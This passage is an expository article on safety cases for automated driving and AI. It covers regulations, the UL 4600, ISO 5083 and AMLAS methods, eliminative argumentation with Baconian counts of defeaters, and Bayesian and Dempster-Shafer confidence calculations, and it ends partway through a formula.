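China has gone further than the UN template requires. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes GB 44721-2026, which China published on 30 July 2026 and will take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard combines the same two top claims as the UN draft. Authorities will review the manufacturer's safety management and audit its safety dossier, and a third party will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. It makes sense to use both, because an audit of documents can miss a fault in the car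 and tests can miss a situation that nobody thought to stage.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, as Inside Global Tech reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had sought comments on the UN template in January. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process and may decline to adopt the template if it gives written reasons. In July NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases among the possible chapters. Comments are open until July 2027.

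Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not finished the rules that put it into practice. Ministers must first issue a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. A consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining legislation. A 2018 Act let ministers list vehicles as automated, but as of June 2026 they had not listed any (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

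### What UL 4600 and ISO 5083 add to the older standards

These laws require a manufacturer to have a safety case but leave much of its content open. Industry standards specify some of that content. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) compares the four main standards.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a loose camera cable that causes a car not to brake for a pedestrian. ISO 21448 deals with functions that are inadequate even when every part works as designed, as when the camera cannot pick out a pedestrian's dark coat against low sun. Engineers call this area "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

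A company could follow both standards and still lack an overall argument that the car is safe without a driver. Mudunuri and colleagues consider them insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. Both standards were developed around cars with a human driver, who could often compensate for a fault or a weak function.

UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure it relies on, and the processes behind it, including the company's safety culture and the software tools its engineers use. A faulty simulator, for example, could invalidate every test run on it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance. Much of the standard consists of prompts about things a developer might have overlooked, which would help with a gap like the child in front of the shuttle only if one of the prompts was close enough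 to that case.

ISO 5083 focuses more on how engineers design, verify and validate the driving system. It includes risk criteria and validation metrics, and also covers cybersecurity and monitoring after launch. Its safety case is an argument that particular features are acceptably safe in particular environments, so a case for motorway driving would not cover city streets.

The four standards therefore fit together fairly well. Work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 produces evidence about faults and inadequate functions, ISO 5083 places that evidence in a development process for automated driving, and UL 4600 helps the developer argue from all of it to the top claim. A developer that follows all four still needs a more detailed method to show that its machine learning works.

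### AMLAS: from a safety requirement to a learned component

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for arguing that one machine-learning component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. Each of its six stages produces evidence and ends with a GSN pattern that the developer fills in.

| Stage | Claim it supports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | The requirements, and descriptions of the system, component and environment |
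| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements correctly translate those of the component | The model's requirements and the results of validating them |
| 3. Data | The data are suitable for training and testing the model | Data requirements, three separate datasets and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model soundly, and it passes their own tests | The model, a development log and internal test results |
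| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Verification results and a log of how the testers obtained them |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Integration test results and a log of erroneous outputs |

Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a component that detects pedestrians at a crossing. In stage 1, the car's engineers require the component to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement does not mention machine learning. It would be less demanding if the car also had a radar that could detect people independently, because the component would no longer be the only protection.

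In stage 2, the developers translate this requirement into one that a model can meet. The model draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian in a camera image. In the AMLAS example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. An oversized box could give the wrong position for the pedestrian.

The translated requirement limits only the boxes that the model produces, so a model that never drew a box would satisfy it. The developers therefore need a second requirement that limits missed pedestrians. Suppose they allow the model to miss 1% of pedestrians in individual images. If the car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 26 metres to stop. From 50 metres away, it has 1.7 seconds before it must start to react, or 17 images at ten per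 second. Missing a pedestrian in one of these images does no harm, but missing the same pedestrian in all 17 causes a collision. If the model misses someone once, perhaps because of an unusual coat, it is more likely to miss them again. A limit on consecutive misses would therefore address the risk of collision better than a limit on misses in individual images.

Stage 3 covers data. The developers need one dataset to train the model, another for their own tests and a third set aside for verification. Images should come from a camera like the car's, mounted at a similar height, and should cover the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). Four kinds of lighting, three of weather, five groups of pedestrians and four positions on or near the crossing make 240 combinations, so 50 images of each would make 12,000. Some combinations, such as wheelchair users in heavy rain at night, are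 rare enough that the developers may have to stage or simulate them.

The labels also have to be accurate enough to test the tolerance. If a pedestrian at 50 metres is 20 pixels wide in the image, the 10% tolerance is 2 pixels. If labellers are typically off by 3 pixels, the test cannot show whether the model meets its requirement.

In stage 4, the developers train the model and test it themselves, changing it until it performs well. These changes can gradually fit the model to their test images, so stage 5 uses data they have not seen. Suppose the finished model misses 60 pedestrians in 12,000 verification images that each show one person, a rate of 0.5%, which is comfortably within the limit. If 48 of those misses are among the 2,400 images of wheelchair users, the model misses 2% of that group, but an assessor who saw only the average would not know. The developers would have to return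 to the data or the training, or perhaps to the requirement itself if it did not say that the limit applied to each group. Such repetition is an expected part of AMLAS.

In Stage 6, the company integrates the model into the car. It may have to compress the model to run on the car's computer, which can change the model's outputs, and dirt on the windscreen can make real images worse than the verification images. The integration tests therefore have to check the component as installed, and whether the car can handle the component's errors. For example, the car might slow down when it cannot get a clear image.

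AMLAS makes gaps easier to find because each stage has to connect to the one before, but its scope is narrow. Its argument explicitly assumes that the engineers gave the component the right safety requirements, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption. It mainly covers supervised learning (training on examples that people have labeled) that finishes before deployment.

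### Aurora's safety case framework

Few companies publish enough of a safety case to show how they argue for a whole vehicle. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, released the upper part of its argument in 2021 as its *Safety Case Framework*. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation ("proficient").
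- It is acceptably safe when something fails ("fail-safe").
- The company evaluates and resolves the safety problems it finds ("continuously improving").
- The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in events nobody can avoid ("resilient").
- The company itself is trustworthy ("trustworthy").

The first two claims roughly match the concerns of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The misuse claim covers not only equipment but also people, such as someone who deliberately blocks a lorry.

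The last claim, trustworthiness, supports the safety case differently from the others. It matters because an assessor has to rely on the company's test reports and on its willingness to report bad results, but a maker's honesty does not make a lorry with a known brake defect any safer. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues distinguished safety arguments from confidence arguments in 2011, and in their terms this claim is partly a confidence argument placed within the safety argument. An assessor should not let a strong safety culture make up for weak evidence about the vehicle.

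Aurora breaks the five claims into narrower ones that indicate what evidence it would need. The public framework does not include that evidence or give a figure for "acceptably safe", so a company could write it before building anything. Outsiders can look for missing claims, but they cannot tell whether any claim is true or how close the vehicle came to failing a test. Withholding the evidence is understandable, since full test results could help competitors and reveal weaknesses to attackers.

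By contrast, the academic paper *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. AMLAS calls for 34 items of safety evidence. The project released its safety case together with the system's code, so anyone can trace a claim to the data behind it. This is useful for learning what a complete case involves. But SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under a deliberately small set of conditions, so the public can learn very little from it about the vehicles they will meet on the road.

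### Patterns for vision-language-action models

The pedestrian example works because the detector is a separate component whose output testers can measure. Some newer cars use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model goes from sensor data to driving decisions, so there may be no bounding box to check. A Japanese paper on GlobalAutoRegs from October 2026 lists the difficulties as limited visibility into decisions and trouble reproducing behaviour and finding the cause of a crash. It proposes that UN experts identify the issues before considering specific requirements. In November, China opened a consultation on draft technical guidance for developing and testing such systems, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

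Vision-language-action (VLA) models add another complication because they turn camera images and written or spoken language into driving actions. A passenger might tell the car to overtake, and the car has to decide whether to obey. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RAISE, for arguing that the car makes this decision safely.

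Yu and colleagues begin with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard technique in the car industry that combines each way a function can fail with a driving situation, then rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They add "safe events", which record what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. They derive two GSN patterns from this analysis, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation.

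They apply the method to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. The analysis covers nine situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Dividing the analysis by situation gives testers a starting point and shows that the same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. "Reverse", for instance, is reasonable in an empty car park but dangerous when a pedestrian is behind the car.

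It is less suited to the variety of language. Nine headings cover what the car is doing, but a passenger can phrase an instruction in countless ways, give two that conflict, or state something false, such as "the road behind is clear". Two branches could each have good evidence, and the car could still fail on a combination that neither covered. The shuttle's hazard log had the same weakness, and open-ended instructions make it worse.

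The reason for accepting safe instructions also needs improvement. Yu and colleagues derive this goal partly from the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator, but that is a reason to want a capable car. A better safety reason would be that refusing an instruction can cause harm, as when a passenger sees a child and tells the car to stop.

In the last step of RAISE, the analyst searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest claims. This is efficient, but it steers the analyst away from counter-evidence, which is the bias that worries Rushby. Yu and colleagues intend the analysis to reveal unmet safety requirements, and they invite others to correct deficits in the patterns. An analyst could go further and search as hard for failed instructions as for successful ones.

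### General-purpose AI models

AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have begun to adapt safety cases to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A typical safety case argues that a model cannot help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and supports this with tests in which the model fails at the necessary tasks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work borrows the name and much of the notation but leaves out practices that make safety cases useful. It concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas established safety engineering starts with hazards early in development and continues until the system is retired. They compare this with aviation, where engineers justify an aircraft engine by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by tests. The criticism is fair, but the comparison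 is limited because engineers can explain how a thicker fan blade withstands a bird strike, while nobody can yet trace most of a large model's behaviour to particular training decisions. The context of use is also harder to define. AMLAS can start from a requirement to detect pedestrians 50 metres away within a stated ODD, but a general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. A safety case for such a model can still address a specific hazard, such as help with a cyberattack, but a claim that the whole model is safe would need limits on its use that few developers impose.

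## Building confidence by removing doubts

When an assessor wants more confidence in a safety claim, developers usually add more support for it, such as another thousand brake tests for the campus shuttle. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) proposed that developers should instead list the reasons for doubting the claim, called defeaters, and show that each one is false. They measure confidence by how many defeaters the developer has eliminated, so under their approach a test that eliminates none is irrelevant, even if it succeeds every time.

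### The philosophy behind the method

The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised people for drawing general rules from lists of confirming instances. He thought that support for a rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, and that a single counterexample overturns the rule. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a critical review for NASA, describes how the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this into a procedure.

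Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. They might have been following the cardboard's smell or shape, so he varied those too. A hundred returns under the same conditions would not have ruled out smell. Cohen ranked such variables by how likely each was to overturn a hypothesis, and made each test include all the variables from the tests before it. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has the grade i|n, read "i out of n".

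The SEI researchers, like the creators of GSN, drew on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, people defend a claim with data and rely on a general rule, often unstated, to get from the data to the claim. If the claim might fail under some conditions, they qualify it with a word such as "presumably". The more of these conditions they can rule out, the less they need the qualifier.

The philosopher John Pollock studied reasonable conclusions that people may have to give up when they learn more. In an example from *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008), someone standing between two clock towers reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other and reports that they agree. Nobody can look at both clocks at once, so the report assumes that the first clock has not moved on in the meantime. Pollock used the word "defeater" for information that can force someone to withdraw such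 a conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues use Pollock's work to find doubts and Cohen's to explain why removing them increases confidence.

### The three types of defeater

Suppose someone argues that Harry is a British citizen because Harry was born in Bermuda. Goodenough and colleagues adapt this example from Toulmin to show three ways of attacking an argument:

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim. For example, Harry may have renounced British citizenship.
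- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the inference, by giving conditions in which the claim could be false even though the evidence is true. For example, Harry's parents may both have been foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, in which case being born there did not make Harry a citizen.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. For example, Harry may actually have been born in London.

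Only the rebutting defeater would make the claim false. If Harry's parents were foreigners, Harry could still have become a citizen later by living in Britain and applying, but Harry's birthplace would no longer be a reason to believe that Harry is a citizen. The SEI method assesses whether the argument justifies belief in the claim, so all three types count as doubts.

The shuttle's safety argument had a defeater of each type. The child bending down in front of the shuttle rebuts the claim that the risk to pedestrians is acceptably low. The detection trial used only standing adults, so the inference from its results to "detects pedestrians" is open to an undercutting defeater. If the brake tests were run on an older software release, that would be an undermining defeater, since the SEI researchers treat results from the wrong version as a fault in the evidence.

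Doubts about evidence and doubts about inference need different remedies, so it helps to separate them. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the example of static analysis, in which a tool searches a program's code for errors without running it. If the tool reports no errors, the result may be wrong because the tool cannot detect some errors, because engineers used it incorrectly or skipped some of the code, or because a reviewer dismissed a genuine warning. A better tool or a second reviewer could remove those doubts about the evidence. But even a perfect result would leave doubts about the inference, because static analysis does not detect timing errors or mistaken requirements. An engineer who calls the evidence "weak" could mean either problem.

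### From a claim to a confidence map

A confidence map is a diagram that links claims and evidence to the doubts about them. It also states the inference rules that most GSN diagrams leave implicit. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein build one for the claim that the developer of a medical device has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design.

They first ask what would make this claim false, and suggest three design errors. Users might press two keys at once by accident, different users might interpret the markings differently, or one press might register twice. The argument relies on the rule that if the developer has dealt with every identified design error, the keypad's design will not cause entry errors. An undercutting defeater for this rule is that the developer may have missed a design error. A GSN diagram that just listed three subgoals under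 the main goal would not show this doubt.

The example then turns to the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. This claim would be false if experts found an ambiguity when they reviewed the design, or if users made errors because they misread the markings. The developer has evidence against both, because the expert review found no ambiguities and the logs of users' trials show no errors. The next step is to look for doubts about each piece of evidence and about what the developer infers from it.

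| Evidence | Doubt | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The experts reviewed an old design | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
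| Logs show no user errors | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| Logs show no user errors | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

The developer has eliminated four of these six doubts, so Baconian confidence in the claim is 4|6. The map also includes two general defeaters, that a review might find ambiguities and that users might misread the markings, which bring its total to eight. These two are left out of the count because the six specific doubts have replaced them, and including both would count the same doubts twice.

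Goodenough and colleagues say the denominator is "not so interesting". They care more about the two remaining doubts, which they call residual doubt, because the developer can decide whether to spend money on removing them. In this case, the developer could run another trial with typical users in typical conditions.

The count can mislead someone who looks only at the fraction of doubts eliminated. If the developer had not run the user trials and had left them out of the map, both doubts about the expert review would still be eliminated and the result would be 2|2, which is called total confidence. Running the trials and reporting their limitations lowers the result to 4|6, even though the developer now knows more about the keypad. An assessor who sees a perfect score should therefore ask which doubts the map leaves out.

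### How the counts combine

The 2012 report works through a simpler example, a program with four blocks of code. A block is a sequence of instructions that the computer always runs from start to finish. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time it reaches the faulty instruction. One test has run successfully through blocks 1, 2 and 4.

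There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block that might contain an error. The test eliminates three of them, for a count of 3|4. The inference rule is that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This is true by definition, so a short proof eliminates the only undercutting defeater, for a count of 1|1. There are three undermining defeaters: the method for judging whether the test passed may be wrong, the test may have used another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be incorrect. The developer has addressed none of them, so the count is 0|3.

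None of the defeaters appears in more than one group, so the authors add them up:

3|4 and 1|1 and 0|3 → (3 + 1 + 0)|(4 + 1 + 3) = 4|8

The 2012 report used a slash for these counts, and a vertical bar replaced it in 2013. The bar makes it clearer that 4|8 is not a half. Reducing it to 1|2 would imply that only one doubt remains instead of four.

The 4|8 result favors the developer because the three blocks count as free of errors only on the basis of the test, and nobody has yet ruled out that the test result is wrong. If the developer counted only the most specific doubts, as in the keypad example, the three doubts about the test would count in place of those about blocks 1, 2 and 4, and the result would be 1|5. Both methods leave the same four doubts open, which supports the paper's advice to look at what remains.

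Adding is more complicated when two claims share a defeater. Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, with i of m defeaters eliminated for one and j of n for the other. The claim itself has p further defeaters, of which the developer has eliminated k. There is always at least one of these, because the step from the subclaims to the claim could be wrong. If the subclaims share no defeaters, the combined count is

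(i + j + k)|(m + n + p)

If all the defeaters of one subclaim also apply to the other, it is

(max(i, j) + k)|(max(m, n) + p)

Suppose the shuttle company has eliminated three of four defeaters for its claim about detection and two of three for its claim about braking. It has not eliminated the doubt that its hazard log is incomplete, which applies to the higher-level claim that these two support. If the lists share no doubts, the combined count is 5|8. If the open doubt on both lists is that the tests used an old software release, the company should count it once, which gives 5|7. If every doubt about braking is also a doubt about detection, the count is 3|5.

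Goodenough and colleagues describe the two formulas as the ends of a range. That is true of the number of doubts and the number eliminated, but not of the ratio between them, because 5/7 is larger than both 5/8 and 3/5. To get the right answer, the developer has to compare the lists and remove the duplicates.

### Why the authors reject a probability

Goodenough and colleagues write that Baconian confidence has "little or nothing to do" with the probability that a claim is true. A Baconian confidence of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four known doubts about a claim. The claim may well be true, whereas a claim with a probability of zero is certainly false.

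They illustrate the difference with the four-block program. Suppose the chance that any one block contains an egregious error is one in a thousand. Before testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After the successful test, only block 3 is in doubt, so the probability rises to 0.999. They think this small increase hides what the test achieved, whereas the change from 0|4 to 3|4 shows that it removed three reasons for doubt.

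This comparison slightly understates the usefulness of probability because it uses the probability of no error. The probability of an error fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, which makes it easy to see that the test removed three quarters of the risk. The list of defeaters is still more useful in one respect, because it identifies block 3 as the place to test next. But the count ignores how likely each error is. If each block had a 30% chance of containing an error, the same test would still give 3|4, even though the program would have a 30% chance of failing in block 3.

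In this approach, a claim can include a probability. A developer could claim that a system is safe with 99.99% probability and count the doubts about that claim. Extra tests would not necessarily improve the count, because if 15,000 successful tests have already eliminated the relevant defeater, 30,000 add nothing more.

*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) combines the two approaches in an example about mathematical proof. By Pythagoras' theorem, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of exactly 5. Suppose the claim is that the long side of a real triangle is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The proof is sound, but the real triangle might not be flat, and its sides and angle might differ from those in the proof. If the short sides are measured to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, each with 99% confidence,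 then the long side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence. Confidence that it is within 0.02 is only 66%, so the claim fails. Most of the error comes from the angle, so measuring the angle more accurately would best support the claim.

In this example, the list of defeaters shows where the proof might not apply to the real triangle, and ordinary probability shows how much that matters. Most doubts in a safety case are harder to measure. Another example from the same source is a proof that nobody can start an engine without authorisation. The model in the proof might not match the actual engine, and no simple formula can turn that doubt into a percentage. The developer can still reduce it, for instance by using a tool to generate the model directly from the engine's code.

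### When a doubt turns out to be justified

The search for doubts can reveal a real problem. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, the claim that it works reliably is false. In 2012 the SEI researchers saw only two responses, which were to fix the system or to narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing. Narrowing the claim makes the failure irrelevant to the argument, but users still have to keep the system out of the cold.

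Goodenough later added other options. The developer might show that the reported failure was a mistake, or might accept the failure and have less confidence in the claim. In the second case, the developer can add a new defeater or "uneliminate" an old one. If the shuttle company had decided its trial conditions were typical and later found they were not, it would have to reopen its doubt about those conditions.

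Rechecking eliminated doubts is especially important for systems that change in use. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert treats assurance as necessary during operation as well as before deployment, and as more pressing when systems depend on AI and adaptation. If a vehicle has received new software since launch, the number of doubts eliminated by launch day is weak evidence of its safety unless someone has rechecked them.

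### What is wrong with counting

The number of doubts depends on how the developer words the argument. The four-block program has only two paths, one of which runs through blocks 1, 2 and 4. If the developer argues that no path contains an egregious error, there are two rebutting defeaters instead of four, and the same successful test gives 1|2 instead of 3|4. The program, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty about block 3 are the same in both arguments. Goodenough and colleagues give this example and conclude that counts from different arguments are not comparable. A regulator therefore couldn't set a pass mark of, say, 9|10, because developers could reach it by dividing the doubts they had eliminated into smaller ones.

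Some doubts also matter much more than others. Graydon imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that random memory errors in a computer corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt alone gives 1|2, but a reader would be far more worried if the first remained. A developer could add ten doubts as remote as the memory error, eliminate them all and raise the count from 1|2 to 11|12 without reducing the doubt about which version was tested.

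The SEI researchers wrote in 2012 that a count should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and they planned to study this further. In a 2013 paper that Graydon quotes, they argued that weights are not essential because developers would not list trivial doubts to make a case look better, just as they would not list extremely unlikely hazards. Graydon replies that honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently, as the example of blocks and paths shows. Graydon is right, and even without trivial doubts, the remaining ones would not be equally important. For the shuttle, "the trial included no children" and "the trial included no one carrying an umbrella" are both reasonable doubts, but the first is much more serious.

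Graydon also objects to adding the counts at all. Cohen's grades were ordinal, so they ranked hypotheses without measuring how far apart they were. Cohen could rank passing three tests above passing two because the tests came in a fixed order and each included the ones before it. He also compared only hypotheses of a similar kind. The SEI method drops these conditions but keeps the name "Baconian probability", and it treats each defeater as one unit that can be added to others. Without a fixed order, a claim with two of three doubts eliminated could have weaker support than a claim with one of three eliminated, if that one was the most serious of the three.

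In partial defence of the SEI researchers, they learned of Cohen's work partly through David Schum, who applied it to the testimony of witnesses. Deciding whether to believe a witness has three stages, which are asking whether they are telling the truth, whether their belief matches what they saw or heard, and whether their senses were accurate. Schum repeatedly wrote that Baconian grades cannot be combined algebraically, but he also gave a formula that adds up the questions answered at all three stages. Graydon interprets the formula as illustrating how unanswered questions accumulate along a chain of reasoning. Even if Schum meant it as a measure, that would not make the questions equally important.

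Graydon recommends giving the SEI count a different name and telling readers that nobody has tested whether it is valid. An ordinal version could still help compare arguments of the same type. For example, the shuttle company and its assessor could agree on a list of doubts about brake tests, ranked from most to least serious, and use it for every software release. If the tests for one release removed the first five doubts and those for the next removed only the first three, the assessor could say that the earlier release had better support, but not by how much.

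The SEI's 2015 report, which named the method eliminative argumentation, settled only part of this dispute. According to Graydon, it advises practitioners to focus on how many doubts remain, not on the number or fraction eliminated. It also uses two marks for the end of a branch, one for a rule that is true by definition and another for a point where the author has assumed that further doubt is unproductive. Reviewers can therefore challenge the author's assumptions without rechecking the logic. But the report still holds that 2|3 gives a claim more support than 1|3, and it says that more work is needed on which calculations are useful. The ranking is reliable if the developer has eliminated one more doubt from the same list, but not if the eliminated doubts are different ones.

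The most serious limitation is that the list of doubts is never complete. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a philosophy talk, describes a familiar worry that reasoning by elimination only moves the problem to listing the alternatives. It notes that unforeseeable alternatives have undone influential arguments of this kind. The shuttle company could eliminate every doubt on its list and reach n|n without having thought of the child bending down in front of the bumper.

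Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and say that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case has this problem, and that a confidence map at least shows reviewers where the developer stopped. This is a good argument for the map but a weaker one for the count. If a reviewer finds two new doubts about a claim with a count of 4|4, the count falls to 4|6, although the claim is no less likely to be true and everyone now understands it better. Judging developers on the count would therefore give them a reason to avoid reviewers who find new doubts.

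### Eliminative argumentation in practice

The most detailed report from industry comes from BlackBerry QNX, whose operating system has safety certificates for use in cars and industrial equipment. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) describes how the company used to write two arguments for each certification. It wrote one in GSN for external auditors and the other as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used to calculate how probabilities affect one another, to convince its own safety engineers. QNX prepared six assurance cases this way between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors.

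For its 2018 certification, QNX added the SEI's three types of doubt to GSN and asked its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed some immediately. Others needed changes that would take time, so it sent thirteen requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland, each explaining a problem and its planned solution.

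One problem concerned static analysis, the results of which QNX programmers must publish whenever they submit code for review. In earlier years, the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule, and both the programmers' answers and a check of random reviews indicated that they did. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when people had not followed it. Some programmers replied that when a reviewer asked for changes, the author did not always publish new results with the revised code. This had worried them for some time, but they had not thought it serious enough to report.

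The engineers also questioned whether customers received the company's list of safety-related bugs on time, and found that it sometimes went out late. They also had doubts about tests in which QNX deliberately introduces faults into the core of its operating system, because the faults were not truly representative of random errors in real use. QNX could not eliminate this doubt completely, so it began to make the tests more realistic.

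Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found all three problems, but audits for six previous certifications had not. That makes the result more impressive than a success on a new product would be. Still, it comes from one company, was reported by an employee, and had no comparison group. Some of the benefit may have come from asking any new question after years of asking the same ones. It is also unclear how dangerous the problems were, and Hobbs describes some as trivial.

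QNX got these results without using Baconian counts. Hobbs calls the approach "still not quantitative" and says the company no longer needed the separate Bayesian network. In 2019 QNX was still exploring how to record its confidence in a piece of evidence and how to weight each part of an argument, and was discussing the method with Goodenough and Weinstock. Its experience is therefore good evidence for searching for doubts in a structured way, but not for counting them.

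Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe a larger eliminative argument, with 509 nodes, for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They call this a medium-sized case. They point out that most published arguments are written to demonstrate new techniques and rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified", unlike the arguments that companies develop in full. The CERN example shows that the method can handle a real system, though reviewers have a lot to check in a confidence map of that size.

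## Calculating confidence through an argument

A Baconian count rises each time a developer eliminates a doubt, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much each rise is worth. Other methods try to calculate how strongly an assessor should believe the top claim. Experts assign a number to each item of evidence and each step of reasoning, and a formula combines these numbers, level by level, up to that claim.

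Part of the campus shuttle's safety argument shows how the main methods differ. The claim is that the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian in plain view. It rests on the subclaims that the shuttle detects pedestrians at least 12 metres ahead and that it stops within 6 metres of detecting them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident about detection and 95% confident about braking. The assessor is only 95% confident that the shuttle stops in time if both subclaims are true, because the software might still fail to pass the detection on to the brakes. A real shuttle would need much higher confidence, but low figures make the differences between methods easier to see.

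### Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network has a node for each statement and an arrow wherever the truth of one statement affects the probability of another. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the nodes that affect it. For a claim C that depends on subclaims A and B, the calculation is

P(C) = Σ P(C | A, B) × P(A, B)

where the sum covers the four combinations of A and B being true or false. In the simplest version, the claim gets no support unless both are true. If the doubts about detection and braking are also unrelated, confidence that the shuttle stops in time is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%.

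That version is too harsh, since a shuttle that detects someone 10 metres ahead instead of 12 can still stop within 6. An expert could put a better figure in the table, but the table doubles in size with each extra subclaim, and ten subclaims need 1,024 rows. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe a shortcut used by Hobbs and Lloyd, the "noisy-AND". The expert gives each subclaim a weight w, for how much its failure would reduce belief in the claim. The expert also gives the step a "leakage" k, the chance that the claim is false even if every subclaim is true. In a common form of the formula, subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ give

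P(C) = (1 − k) × ∏ (1 − wᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

With a leakage of 0.05 and weights of 0.7 for detection and 0.5 for braking, confidence in the shuttle rises to 86%.

The main attraction of these networks is that they can represent related doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, a mistake in the specification can lead to both a faulty program and a faulty test oracle, which judges whether a test passed. The faulty oracle may then approve the faulty program. Testers can reduce this danger by accepting only specifications that are easy to test. According to the probabilities in the example's tables, this cuts the chance that an incorrect program passes from about 14% to 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby print 33% and 13%, which fit the tables only if one entry is 86% instead of the printed 30%. The error does little harm here, because they admit that they plucked the numbers "from the air"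 and mainly want to show that the oracle is the weak point. In a real safety case, such an error could matter a great deal, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the wrong figure.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these two cases. An expert divides one unit of "mass" among belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and an uncommitted part for what the evidence leaves open. The plausibility of a claim is one minus the disbelief.

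Suppose the assessor gives the detection claim a belief of 0.85, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncommitted mass of 0.10. The braking claim gets 0.925, 0.025 and 0.05. Splitting each uncommitted mass evenly between belief and disbelief would give the earlier 90% and 95%. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reproduce a rule by Cyra and Górski for a claim that needs all its subclaims:

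Belief(C) = Belief(W) × ∏ Belief(Aᵢ)

Disbelief(C) = Belief(W) × (1 − ∏ Plausibility(Aᵢ))

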